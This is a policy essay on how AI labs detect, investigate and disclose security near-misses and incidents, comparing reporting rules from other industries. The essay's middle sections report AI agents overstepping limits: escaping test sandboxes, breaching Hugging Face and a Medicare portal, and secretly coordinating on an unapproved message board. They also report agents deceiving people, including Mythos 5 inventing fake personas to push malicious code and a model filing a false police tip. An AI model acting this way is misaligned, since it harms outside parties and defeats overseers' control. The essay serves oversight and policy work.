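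The eight events that the strict filter misses are unlikely to be a random selection. If engineers built the filter from past attacks, it will be much better at catching similar attacks than new ones. A thief who logs in with a valid password during office hours may look less suspicious than an employee who mistypes her password ten times. Investigators could therefore learn the most from the events the filter misses.

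A lab can reduce this conflict by using different thresholds for different decisions. It could read all 517 reports internally, investigate the ones that still look serious, and send outside the lab only those that meet a strict test. A government office with three analysts could read 32 reports a month from each of several labs but might not be able to use 517.

### Samples, counts and trends

A lab that uses the strict filter can still find out roughly what it is missing, but reading a random sample of the alerts that didn't become reports works badly when serious events are rare. In the example, 9,968 alerts fail the strict filter and eight of them are serious. A random sample of 500 would have only about a one-in-three chance of including any of the eight.

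Sampling the alerts that pass the loose filter but fail the strict one is much more efficient. Assuming the loose filter catches everything the strict one does, there are 485 of these alerts, and six are serious. A sample of 100 has about a 75 percent chance of including at least one serious event. The analysts would then read 132 reports instead of 517. They would find 13 serious events on average, compared with 12 under the strict filter alone, and would learn whether the strict filter was missing enough to need changing. One serious event in the sample would suggest about five among the 485, though with a wide margin of error.

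An outside auditor could use the same method. When NERC studied the grid standard, it couldn't say how many attempts utilities had detected but not reported. A sample of those unreported events would have given it an estimate.

Aggregate counts take even less work because software can produce them, and a sudden rise in refused logins can reveal a stolen list of passwords. Labs could share these totals with each other or a government office without describing their defences in detail. But one careful attempt to steal the weights adds only one to the total, which nobody would notice, so counts can't replace reports of individual events that came close to a serious loss.

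A trend report also compares counts over time and explains them. The most useful trend may be how far attackers get. If a lab blocks the same number of attempts every quarter but the share that reaches the last barrier rises from 2 to 10 percent, the earlier barriers are getting weaker or the attackers are getting better. Near-misses can also show that staff are increasingly departing from written policy, as when more and more engineers share a login to save time.

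Trends are only meaningful if the lab keeps counting the same things. A new detector can double the number of recorded near-misses without any change in the danger. Comparisons between companies are harder. When the oil industry's trade forum collected accident statistics, the companies had different criteria for which injuries to count, which made the relationship between minor injuries and deaths difficult to interpret.

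### Tens of thousands of episodes

Labs' own AI agents could produce far more near-misses than outsiders do. On 26 September 2026, the news site Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents involving frontier models (Mills, 2026).

According to Mills, the number covers cases in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as trying to avoid a monitor, escaping a closed test environment or hijacking a website. The cases occurred over recent months, both in internal tests and in the real world, and include failed and successful attempts. Some came from tests resembling red-teaming, in which a company deliberately tries to make a model misbehave. Most are not known to have caused harm outside the lab, although the investigations were still under way.

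So the number is not a count of security breaches or near-misses. It is also hard to check, because Mills attributes it to unnamed sources and doesn't break it down by company, severity or type of event. Digital Trends' *AI giants are probing ‘tens of thousands’ of security incidents* repeated the number but relied on Axios.

The scale is plausible, however. Mills's sources said that Anthropic and other companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so even rare misbehaviour adds up. Anthropic reported that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5 percent of runs in one set of experiments. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 attempts. The rate in ordinary use should be much lower, because Anthropic designed these tasks so that the model couldn't complete them without escaping.

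These episodes also aren't comparable to the 10,000 raw alerts in the worked example, because someone or something had already picked them out as problematic. Unless outsiders know how loose the selection criteria were, they can't tell whether the total reflects thousands of serious control problems or labs that flag almost everything.

A rule that required a separate report for each episode would produce far more reports than the 17 that the grid standard produced in five years. But many of the episodes are probably repetitions. If an agent finds the same open network route in 900 runs of one test, the lab has one fault to fix and could describe it in a single report that gives the number of runs. The Energy Department's 2024 order similarly lets a site report everything from a planned search as one incident.

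Grouping episodes by cause is also easier with agents than with human attackers, because a lab can rerun the same test. It can close the network route, repeat the 900 runs and see whether the agent stops or finds another way out. AI executives and safety researchers told Mills that the newest models are extraordinarily persistent and often get past restrictions using techniques no human had thought of. The agent may therefore find another route each time the lab closes one, but the lab can learn this in a test, whereas with an outside thief it might have to wait for the next attack.

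## What AI labs have detected, investigated and disclosed

A voluntary reporting system works only if labs look for failed attacks and tell others about them. In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details about its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. The intrusion was therefore a near-miss for the model weights, although the loss of technical details was itself an incident.

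OpenAI's executives told staff about the intrusion in April 2023 but didn't tell the public, the FBI or other law enforcement. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times report that relied on two anonymous sources, gives their reasons. The hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and the executives thought this was a private person who, as far as they knew, had no connection to another country's government. The public learned of the intrusion in July 2024.

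Both reasons concern the harm this hacker did and leave out what other companies could have learned from how the hacker got in. The FBI was also probably better placed than OpenAI to find out who the hacker worked for. In OpenAI's defence, the stolen details may not have been very dangerous. Daniela Amodei, the president of its rival Anthropic, told the Times in 2024 that the theft of her company's latest technology probably wouldn't do great harm.

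### The dispute over Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on safety at OpenAI. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* summarises the account he gave in a podcast interview. He wrote an internal memo that called the company's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key secrets. He showed it to a few colleagues and leaders, most of whom, he says, found it helpful.

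A few weeks later, OpenAI had a major security incident, and Aschenbrenner sent the memo to a couple of board members. According to him, the board then pressed the company's leaders about security, the leaders were very unhappy with him, and human resources gave him an official warning.

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in the spring of 2024. Woo and Palazzolo reported in The Information that the company had dismissed two researchers for allegedly leaking information, and that it wasn't clear what they had leaked. Aschenbrenner says that in his case it was a document on safety and security measures, which he had cleared of sensitive details and shared with outside researchers, as people at OpenAI normally did. The company objected to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do anything a human brain can) by 2027–2028. He says OpenAI had already published a similar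 timeline. He also says the company told him that the security memo was the reason he was being fired rather than warned.

OpenAI denies this. A spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, said the company appreciated his concerns but that they "did not lead to his separation". According to NDTV, the denial also covered the concerns he had raised with the board.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company can have good reason to fire someone for sharing a confidential document, even if he had earlier annoyed his managers with a fair complaint. But under a just culture policy, someone would have to judge the memo and the document separately. If Aschenbrenner's account is accurate, OpenAI treated his security warning as making a later offence worse, which is the reverse of how American aviation regulators treat a pilot's report.

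The dispute may also have affected people who had no part in it. The same week as the interview, a group of current and former OpenAI employees called for stronger whistleblower protection and said many of them feared retaliation.

### Five cases from 2026

In 2026, most publicly known cases involved the labs' own AI agents rather than hackers. Five of them show the different ways such events come to light. The dates come mainly from the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026).

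| Target and date | Result | Who noticed | Time until the public knew | Who investigated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library and Archives Canada, 28 May and 9 June | Failed | Transluce, a research lab | 16 to 18 weeks | Transluce; the Canadian government; OpenAI |
| Australia's Medicare statistics portal, 18 June | Succeeded | Unclear; OpenAI told Australia | 14 weeks | Probably OpenAI |
| Hugging Face, July | Succeeded | Hugging Face | Days; about a week until OpenAI took responsibility | OpenAI; researchers from METR and Redwood Research |
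| A police tip website in Philadelphia, 18 July | Failed | Anthropic, it seems | 12 weeks | Anthropic |
| A software project on GitHub, 25–28 July | Failed | The project's maintainer; the UK AI Security Institute | One week after the Institute noticed | The Institute; Anthropic |

### Mythos 5 and the GitHub project

In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, told agents to find a piece of protected data in a simulated computer network. It ran this challenge 122 times with seven models. To measure what the models could do at their best, it gave them internet access and turned off the developers' filters against hacking.

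According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in ten of the runs went beyond the simulation and took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. It seems to have expected this to open a way into the simulated network, according to Thubron's *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test*. The agent invented several people who urged the project's maintainer to accept the code. The attack failed when the maintainer refused, but AISI didn't yet know it had happened.

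On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through a network that hides where traffic comes from. They stopped the tests and isolated the machines within about an hour, and AISI published an account on 4 August. The agents' activity had begun three days earlier, and AISI admits that it could have noticed sooner. Staff found the activity through general network monitoring because AISI had no monitoring of the test itself as it ran.

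AISI also acknowledges that it was too slow to reconsider internet access as models became more capable. It says the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow and depended on human vigilance. An organisation that wanted to look good could easily have described the same event as a success for the maintainer.

The initial report pointed to several faults in the test. Some instructions wrongly led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules, and nothing told it to leave real people alone. An inquiry that stopped there would have led to corrected instructions and restricted internet access.

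Anthropic and AISI kept investigating and published results on 23 October. Anthropic replayed the run from a particular point in the record. According to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026), Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83 percent of the replays, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models. The comparison doesn't show how often the other models would have reached that point by themselves, but a difference this large suggests that the model, and not only the test setup, contributed to the attack.

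AISI found that Mythos 5 often continued after being told that its target was a real person unconnected with the test. Anthropic says its newer models are less likely to act this way. The planned outside review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, could help check that claim, which Anthropic has an interest in making.

### Divorce records in Canada and a murder in Philadelphia

The attempts on Library and Archives Canada were much cruder. Agents sent 899 queries to its search page about divorce records from 1905 to 1911, and 13 of these contained material meant to find a security flaw, according to The Canadian Press' *AI agent attempted to hack Library and Archives Canada* (2026). None seems to have worked. Canada's cyber security centre said there was no indication that anyone had compromised government systems.

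Transluce, a San Francisco lab that monitors AI activity, found the queries in records captured by Portugal's national web archive. It told the Canadian government on 28 September, 111 days after the second round of attempts, and published its findings two days later. Transluce said the tactics resembled those of agents it had linked to OpenAI, but that it couldn't confidently attribute these attempts to the company (Reuters' *AI agents tried to hack a Canadian govt website*). OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and had briefed Canadian officials.

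Thirteen crude queries matter more if a frontier developer's agents sent them, because the developer could find out why the agents turned from searching to hacking and whether they did the same elsewhere. The same queries from an amateur would hardly deserve an investigation. Transluce could see the queries but not the agents' instructions or reasoning. Only the lab that ran the agents has those records, and it can't report the attempt until it knows the agents were its own.

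In the Philadelphia case, which involved no hacking, Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in the page's form, claiming that it might have information. The tip was marked as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police.

Anthropic said it took 72 days to detect the tip, according to the Mitiga executive writing in TechRadar. Anthropic published the case on 9 October, which would be 11 days after it found out. This supports voluntary disclosure, because the police apparently didn't know that an AI model had written the tip. It also shows the limits of ordinary security monitoring, because filling in a public form doesn't look like an attack. Anthropic needed to compare what the model did with what it was supposed to do.

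### Two successful breaches

The two successful breaches show that labs can miss a breach and may disclose details once the victim knows. Hugging Face detected an intrusion in July and suspected an AI agent. About a week later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. The models had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw while OpenAI was testing them with reduced restrictions in an environment that was supposed to be closed. According to Thubron, the attack lasted more than four days and also compromised accounts on four other online services.

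OpenAI may have had chances to stop its AI agents before they reached Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the agents broke into OpenAI's own systems first. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly slows research after its own models secretly coordinated hacks* describes activity that went undetected for weeks.

There had also been signs on public websites. The programmer Simon Willison has summarised a timeline in which agents began using small public wikis, which anyone can edit, on 11 May. A human moderator cleaned up the spam on one of them on 2 June, and two weeks later the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. The activity stopped on 22 June, and Willison presumes that OpenAI shut the agents down. If he is right, somebody at OpenAI knew weeks before the attack on Hugging Face that its agents were doing unwanted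 things on the open internet. A formal investigation at that point might have found the weakness in time.

After the breach, OpenAI let two METR staff members and a Redwood Research researcher investigate on its premises for a total of six days (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They studied events from 26 June to 13 July, examining how agents had used an unapproved shared message board to coordinate the attack. In their findings, published on 26 August, they say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

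This is much better than a company's own account, because the investigators could contradict OpenAI. But OpenAI had invited them and could redact their report. Six days is also a short time to investigate an attack that involved so many interacting agents. The investigators examined only the agents' behaviour, so it would take another inquiry to establish why the company didn't act on earlier signs.

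Australia waited longer for an explanation. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent got into a public portal for Medicare statistics. The portal held totals for health spending and drug subsidies but no personal information. According to TechRadar, OpenAI told Australia 84 days later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September after a phone call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and complained that the company had taken too long. OpenAI later apologised.

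Australia could have lost evidence as well as time because of the delay. The Mitiga executive points out that many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days. If the portal did so, officials had six days left to save the records of the breach. But the Australian government apparently knew for two weeks before it told the public, so OpenAI is not responsible for all of the 14 weeks in the table.

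### One testing company, four disclosures

Bloomberg reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google have all disclosed hacking incidents in tests overseen by Irregular, an Israeli security company. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure, and said his staff hadn't set up the isolation controls as intended.

In one scenario, Irregular invented a company name that happened to match a real website. Because the test machines had internet access by mistake, some models attacked the real site. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says such cases occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. They were hard to spot because almost everything in the logs of a hacking test looks suspicious.

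After OpenAI's announcement on 21 July, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three in which its models had broken into real organisations. It published this on 30 July. Before this review, Anthropic had usually checked only a sample of the records from such tests, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A random sample of 1 percent of the runs would have had about a 3 percent chance of including any of the three breaches.

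Meta disclosed its case on 5 August. Google's Gemini had broken into three companies in May, but Google confirmed this only on 18 September, and the public learned of it because the Wall Street Journal had asked. The difference in timing may partly reflect when each lab found out, but by early August Google had strong reason to check its own tests with Irregular.

Irregular says it notified the affected parties and timed its report to follow its customers' announcements. That is normal courtesy toward clients, but it meant the company best placed to see the common fault was among the last to describe it publicly. A confidential reporting system could let a supplier like Irregular warn every lab that uses its tests without identifying the affected clients.

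### Attempts to steal weights and secrets

The labs have disclosed much less about outsiders and staff who try to steal from them. The essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* collects the known lapses, including the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI. In April 2026, on the day Anthropic released its Mythos Preview model to a limited set of organisations, an unauthorised group reportedly reached the model through a contractor's access. The previous month, a badly configured publishing system had revealed information about the model early, and Anthropic had accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code.

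None of these is a failed theft of weights. The group that gained access to Mythos Preview could use the model, which is different from copying its weights. The source code was exposed by a mistake rather than an attack, and outsiders could see that kind of mistake for themselves.

Someone has probably tried to steal weights from the leading labs. The labs may tell one another or the government in confidence, and they may have sensible reasons not to announce what they detected. Whatever their reasons, the public record contains many cases of misbehaving agents and almost none of spies or dishonest employees, but this does not show that agents are the greater threat to the weights.

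OpenAI and Anthropic regularly publish reports about criminals and governments that misuse their products. These reports show the companies catching someone else's wrongdoing, while an account of how a thief nearly got a model's weights would also have to describe the company's own weak points. Their willingness to publish misuse reports is therefore weak evidence of whether they would disclose an attempted theft.

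### Whether outsiders had to force disclosure

Labs can fairly claim to have disclosed more than the law required. OpenAI arguably had no duty under state law to report even the Hugging Face breach, but it let outside researchers examine the incident. Anthropic searched for breaches that the victims apparently hadn't traced to the company. It also published the full record of a run in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, so that others could check Anthropic's analysis.

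The Mitiga executive counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that the four labs disclosed between July and October. In about half of them, the actions reached an outside party. The other half are better evidence of voluntary disclosure, since outsiders would probably never have learned of them. For example, Anthropic said that models had exploited configuration mistakes in its internal test environments without compromising anything outside. Only Anthropic could have revealed these near-misses, although it didn't say how many there were.

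The disclosures began when Hugging Face, a victim, went public. OpenAI then took responsibility, and Anthropic says that OpenAI's disclosure prompted its own search. By then, Gemini had already broken into three companies and an OpenAI agent had entered the Medicare portal, but the public didn't know about either incident. The labs might have started looking without Hugging Face's disclosure, but nothing in the record shows that they were about to.

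Labs probably find a larger share of events themselves than the five cases suggest. Outsiders can detect only events that leave traces outside the lab, and journalists write about those in which a company seems to have hidden something. If a lab found a near-miss and told only its competitors through the Frontier Model Forum, the case wouldn't appear in any public comparison.

A legal duty to report would also have made less difference in some cases than critics assume. Anthropic failed to notice the Philadelphia tip for ten weeks, then published it within two weeks of finding it. A 15-day deadline that starts at discovery would have changed nothing, but better monitoring could have brought the case to light in July. A duty to report might have mattered a great deal for Google's breaches, depending on when the company knew about them.

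The cases suggest that labs will disclose embarrassing events once the subject is public and their competitors are disclosing theirs. They give much less reason to expect a lab to disclose first. They also support requiring labs to search their records after a warning, since Anthropic's review found breaches that a duty to report alone would have left undiscovered. Kumari notes that in October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries called for independent oversight and a registry of significant safety incidents. A registry limited to significant incidents could miss events like the Canadian queries.

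### What the labs promise

Labs had published few commitments of this kind before the incidents of 2026. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, compared companies' policies and found no published framework from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI for reporting serious incidents.

Two of the labs had made narrower promises to governments. Anthropic said it would notify a US government body if a model needed more than its second level of protection. Google DeepMind said it aimed to share information if a model reached a critical level of capability and posed a serious risk to public safety that the company hadn't dealt with. Both promises depend on what a model can do, so neither covers a failed attempt to steal an existing model, even if the thief got past all but one of the barriers around it.

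OpenAI told the Institute that it had formal response plans with "escalation thresholds", people assigned to lead the response and staff on call. This suggests that it has some test for when an event needs more attention, but it didn't say what the test is. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, claimed to have an emergency plan with a set trigger, a named commander, a round-the-clock duty roster and a way to reach government agencies within 24 hours. Z.ai gave more detail, but this is the company's own account, and an outsider still can't tell whether the stolen password would trigger the plan.

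The closest thing to a published threshold for investigation came from Anthropic in August 2026. The company built a system that monitors its test environments for models that aggressively probe their environment, try to escape or unexpectedly get internet access. If it detects this, the system blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. Anthropic has also asked the organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to stop any run that exceeds its permitted scope and alert a person.

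Like L. Good's proposed test for the grid, this threshold can cover failed attempts without requiring staff to judge intent. But an alert may not lead to an investigation. Anthropic found that people reviewing its training environments had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors as false alarms, which let flawed environments stay in use. A lab could reduce that risk by requiring a short written reason for each dismissal and having a second person check some of the dismissals. Anthropic's threshold also applies only to agents, so it doesn't help a lab decide when to investigate an outsider with a stolen password or an employee who copies files.

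Staff need a way to report what such monitors miss, and how well they are protected depends on the details of the policy. Aschenbrenner says his first memo caused him no trouble while he shared it only with colleagues and managers, and that the warning came after he took it to the board. A policy that protected only reports to managers wouldn't have helped him, so protection should also cover reports to the board. Someone other than the managers criticised in a report should decide any later disciplinary case against its author. The lab could still punish a real leak, but it would have to prove the leak without counting the earlier warning against the employee.

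## How each rule would treat the same six events at an AI lab

Anthropic's published threshold covers an agent that tries to escape from a test, but not a stolen password or a copied file. The rules from other industries have gaps too, which are easiest to see by applying each rule to the same invented events:

- **A blocked scan.** A stranger's computer checks addresses across the whole internet for open entry points. The lab's firewall blocks it.
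- **A stolen password.** An outsider enters a password that an engineer typed into his fake login page, but the phone check stops him.
- **An intruder.** An outsider spends two days in the lab's internal network but never reaches the server that holds the model weights.
- **A blocked copy.** An employee tries to copy restricted files about a training method to a personal drive. Software stops him, and he says he chose the wrong folder.
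- **An approach.** A man whom the lab suspects of working for a foreign intelligence service offers a researcher a consulting fee and asks how her team trained its latest model. She refuses to answer.
- **An agent's attempt.** Somebody leaves a network route open in a hacking test that should be closed. An AI agent uses the route to try to log in to another company's server, which rejects the login.

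Only the state laws are about AI labs. For the other rules, the table treats the weights and restricted files as whatever the rule protects, such as control systems or classified information, and the internal network as part of the protected area. In rules about pilots, lab staff take the pilots' place.

| Event | Grid standard | Nuclear plant rule | Defence contractor rule | Aviation reporting system | State AI laws |
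|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked scan | Record; report only if the lab's own criteria count it | Nothing, unless it may be preparation for an attack | Nothing | Voluntary report | Nothing |
| Stolen password | Record; report by the end of the next day if the lab's criteria count it | Report in 4 hours if it could have exposed the weights | Report; possible discipline for the engineer | Voluntary report; engineer's protection uncertain | Nothing |
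| Intruder | Record; report in 1 hour | Report in 4 hours; written report in 60 days | Inquiry; report | Voluntary report; protection uncertain | Nothing |
| Blocked copy | Record; report only if the lab's criteria count it | Report in 4 hours on suspicion alone; written report in 60 days | Inquiry; probably a report that names him; discipline | Voluntary report; no penalty if it was a mistake | Nothing |
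| Approach | Nothing | Report in 8 hours if it may be preparation for a cyberattack | Report; no discipline | Voluntary report | Nothing |
| Agent's attempt | Record; probably no report | Record the open route within 24 hours | Nothing | Voluntary report; test engineer protected | Report only if the agent deceived the lab and showed a materially increased catastrophic risk |

Only the contractor rule expressly requires an inquiry, but a nuclear operator would need one to write its 60-day report, and a utility has to look into an event before classifying it. The contractor rule is also the only one that deals with discipline by an employer. Protection is marked "uncertain" in the aviation column because that system excludes crimes.

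### Why the rules disagree

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, offer a way to sort out these differences. They studied nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe each reporting system by seven design choices:

1. **Policy goal**: learning from events, or holding somebody accountable.
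2. **Actors**: who submits reports and who receives them.
3. **Type of incident**: safety, security or rights.
4. **Level of risk**: a dangerous condition, people's exposure to it, a near-miss or actual harm.
5. **Enforcement**: mandatory or voluntary.
6. **Anonymity**: who learns the reporter's name.
7. **Follow-up**: sharing lessons, publishing them, auditing the company or taking regulatory action.

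The rules disagree about the agent mostly because they cover different types of incident. Wei and Heim use "security" to mean protecting AI systems from outsiders and "safety" to mean protecting outsiders from AI systems. The grid, nuclear and contractor rules deal with security, so they cover an intruder but barely cover an agent that attacks somebody else. The state laws deal mainly with the harm a model does, so the agent's attempt is the only one of the six events they could require a lab to report. Wei and Heim exclude security incidents from their study, so their conclusions apply directly to the agent and only by analogy to the other five events.

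The rules also differ in the level of risk they cover. Wei and Heim found that mandatory reporting generally applies to severe harm, and that near-miss reporting tends to be voluntary. The state laws fit this pattern, unlike the grid and nuclear rules. The nuclear rule covers dangerous conditions that nobody has exploited, so the lab would have to record the open network route even if no agent had found it.

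Rules with different policy goals would treat the blocked copy differently. A defence contractor has to establish who was at fault, while the aviation system keeps the employee's account away from anyone who could punish him. Wei and Heim say that systems with both goals are rare because the goals usually call for opposite designs. A lab would probably need separate channels for learning why the software had to block the copy and for deciding whether the employee was trying to steal it.

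### Ranking the targets

A rule-maker could base the reporting threshold on what the attacker targeted. RAND's 2024 study focused on model weights because they are the product of the computing power, data and technical improvements that went into a model. A thief also needs a description of the model's structure to run a stolen copy, but can sometimes work it out from the weights.

In its 2026 study of training methods and other know-how, RAND considers some methods more valuable in some respects than any single model, because stolen weights give the thief only one working model, while a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. But a thief who can't afford to train models can do little with a method except sell it. A criminal gang would probably prefer the weights, while a rival state with large data centres might prefer the method.

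RAND doesn't rank the targets, but its reasoning suggests an order:

1. the weights of the most capable unpublished models, together with the keys and login systems that protect them;
2. training methods that work on many models and that rivals are unlikely to discover soon;
3. training data, which often come from public sources or commercial suppliers;
4. weights that the lab has already published, where protecting a particular copy achieves nothing.

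American data breach laws show why the keys belong at the top. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies then didn't report thefts even when the thief also took the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent, according to research by Kesari that Wei and Heim cite. A rule that exempted encrypted weights would let labs avoid reporting the same kind of theft.

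Ranking events by target is hard because investigators often don't know what the attacker wanted. The intruder may have been looking for the weights, or may have broken in to send spam. Attackers also reach valuable targets through unimportant ones, so a lab that ignores a compromised calendar server may miss the start of a serious theft. The target's value is therefore more useful for deciding how urgently to report an event than for deciding whether to investigate it.

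A law that covers only weights would also miss the blocked copy and the approach. The 20 experts at RAND's May 2025 workshop for the study of know-how consistently put threats from human intelligence, such as bribery and probing conversations, at the top of their concerns. The group was small and had been asked to consider know-how rather than weights, but its concern makes sense because a researcher can reveal know-how in conversation.

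### Counting the barriers

The number of barriers an attacker passed is easier to establish than his aims, but it can be misleading. Suppose one lab has two barriers in front of its weights and another has six. If both must report once an outsider passes two barriers, the first lab will report only after a theft, while the second will report with four barriers still standing. It makes more sense to count the barriers that remained, so that both labs would report when only one was left.

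Barriers aren't equally strong, however, and some fail together. If the same help desk can reset both the password and the phone check, one persuasive caller can defeat both. A lab could also add weak barriers to avoid reporting. RAND's 2024 benchmark for withstanding organised criminals and insiders includes two independent layers of security. A reporting rule could similarly count only barriers that no single mistake or person can defeat.

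A barrier's strength also depends on the attacker. RAND divides attacks into five classes. The second is roughly one capable professional working for several weeks with up to $10,000. The fifth is comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and the resources of a state. Eight of the 38 attack methods in the 2024 study are probably out of reach for attackers in the three weakest classes but feasible for those in at least one of the two strongest.

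The phone check may be a serious obstacle to the lone professional but only a minor delay for the state agency. After one refused login, the lab doesn't know which of them it is dealing with. If it always assumes the most capable attacker, it will report almost everything, so a rule would have to specify what kind of attacker to assume. For example, the rule could require a report when the remaining barriers would probably not have stopped a criminal group.

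### Intent, repetition and novelty

The employee who says he chose the wrong folder may be telling the truth. The nuclear rule requires a report of a suspected insider attack, so the operator doesn't have to determine his intent before reporting. RAND's attack classes support this caution by putting an insider with little money in the same class as a criminal syndicate with $1 million, because a lab has to invest about as much to defend against either.

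But reporting him on suspicion can be very unfair. If his explanation is true, a government file may still link him to espionage, and he may later be turned down for a job because of it and never find out why. A lab could reduce this risk by leaving his name out of the first report and adding it only if the evidence points to a deliberate act. Without names, though, an agency can't connect two attempts by the same person at different labs. The lab could at least keep his name ready in case the agency has a specific reason to ask for it.

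A trivial event can need an explanation if it recurs. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* says that an Anthropic test model submitted a visa application through a public form on the State Department's website in May, then 19 more in August. The department processed none of them, and nobody's systems were compromised, but the repetition suggests a fault in the test or the model. If a lab notices the first such event, a brief inquiry may prevent the rest.

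A rule based on repetition must define what counts as the same event. If the lab can count 19 forms as one event, it can also describe 19 separate attacks as one "campaign" and report them only once. Grouping events by cause therefore works only if the lab reports again when the cause turns out to be different.

A rule based on novelty wouldn't require a report of the blocked scan, because every company on the internet receives the same one. It might require a report of a scan that used an unknown flaw in the firewall, even if the scan failed. But a lab can judge only whether an attempt is new to that lab. A fake login page that seems familiar to one security team may be part of a campaign that nobody else has noticed, and only someone who sees reports from several labs could tell.

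### Apollo Research's test

A rule could also define a surprising event by making the lab write down in advance what it expects. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes this on behalf of Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether AI models deceive their developers and evaluators. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a *national security case*, a structured argument that the model doesn't threaten national security. Evidence such as test results would support each claim. An incident would be any event that weakens one of the claims, whether or not it caused harm.

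The developer would have 24 hours from discovering the incident to tell a government agency what happened, what effects it had and what the developer had done about it. The agency could coordinate an emergency response. Afterwards, it could examine the model and the developer's records to find the cause, and require all relevant developers to improve their safeguards.

Ortega modelled this partly on nuclear power, where operators report failed safeguards even when no accident follows. In 2024, a company told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that a structure meant to contain radiation after a meltdown had been out of order for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown.

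The test's result for each of the six events depends on exactly what the lab claimed. If the lab claimed that agents can't get out of its closed tests, the agent's attempt weakens that claim because the network route was open, even though the other company rejected the login. If the lab claimed only that its models can't break into a well-defended company, the rejected login doesn't weaken the claim and may even support it. Similarly, the stolen password undermines a claim that staff recognise fake login pages, but not a claim that two checks protect every account.

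This gives labs a reason to claim as little as possible, as Ortega acknowledges. One suggested remedy is for the agency to review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. But it is harder to tell whether a particular event weakens a broader claim, so some of the vagueness the proposal is meant to remove would return.

Ortega also doesn't say how much evidence it takes to weaken a claim. Apollo Research's *Capturing and Countering Threats to National Security* (2025), a short summary of the proposal, defines an incident as a situation that "invalidates" the safety case by weakening a claim. That test seems stricter, because a single odd login might weaken a claim without coming close to invalidating the whole safety case.

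As written, the proposal covers only publicly released models and the threats they pose, not theft from the lab. It would not cover the agent in a closed test if the model was unreleased. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write such cases for internal use too. A lab could also add claims about its own security, for example that no single employee can copy the weights. The blocked attempt to copy the weights would then test that claim directly.

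### Deadlines and recipients

Suppose the lab discovers the intruder at 5 p.m. on a Friday. The nuclear rule would require a report by 9 p.m. The grid standard would require one within an hour of when the lab classifies the event. Ortega's deadline would be 5 p.m. on Saturday. The AI Incident Reporting Act, the House bill with a seven-day limit, would give the lab until the following Friday if the intrusion counted as a reportable incident.

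Wei and Heim suggest that a phased report may suit severe incidents, with the lab sending a short notice soon after discovery and its findings later. This gives the government time to respond without forcing the lab to guess at causes. However, an intruder who is still inside the network may be able to read an emailed notice, and a security team might reasonably want to watch him for a day before doing anything that could alert him. A rule could allow for this by accepting the first notice by telephone and letting the recipient agree in writing to delay any wider warning.

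Who receives the notice affects what labs are willing to put in it. Wei and Heim found that regulators usually run mandatory systems, while agencies without regulatory powers tend to run systems for learning. They add that a regulator may not want to attract reports that make its own oversight look bad. But an agency without regulatory powers may struggle to get companies to take part. NASA also runs a confidential reporting system for American railways, and despite NASA's reputation, only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Some later left because they thought the system was ineffective.

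Some evidence supports requiring reports to officials with enforcement powers. Kesari found that requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by about 10 percent on average, possibly because companies became more careful. This is weaker evidence about failed attempts to steal model weights, because victims eventually notice thefts of customers' data, while nobody outside the lab may ever know that a report of a failed attempt is missing.

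A separate RAND study of security rules in the nuclear, chemical and healthcare sectors lists four things a compliance system needs: leadership and institutional capacity, clear requirements, checks on compliance, and enforcement. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has called incident reporting a national security duty, but at least the last two of these are missing, because its statement didn't explain how it would check compliance or penalise labs that don't report.

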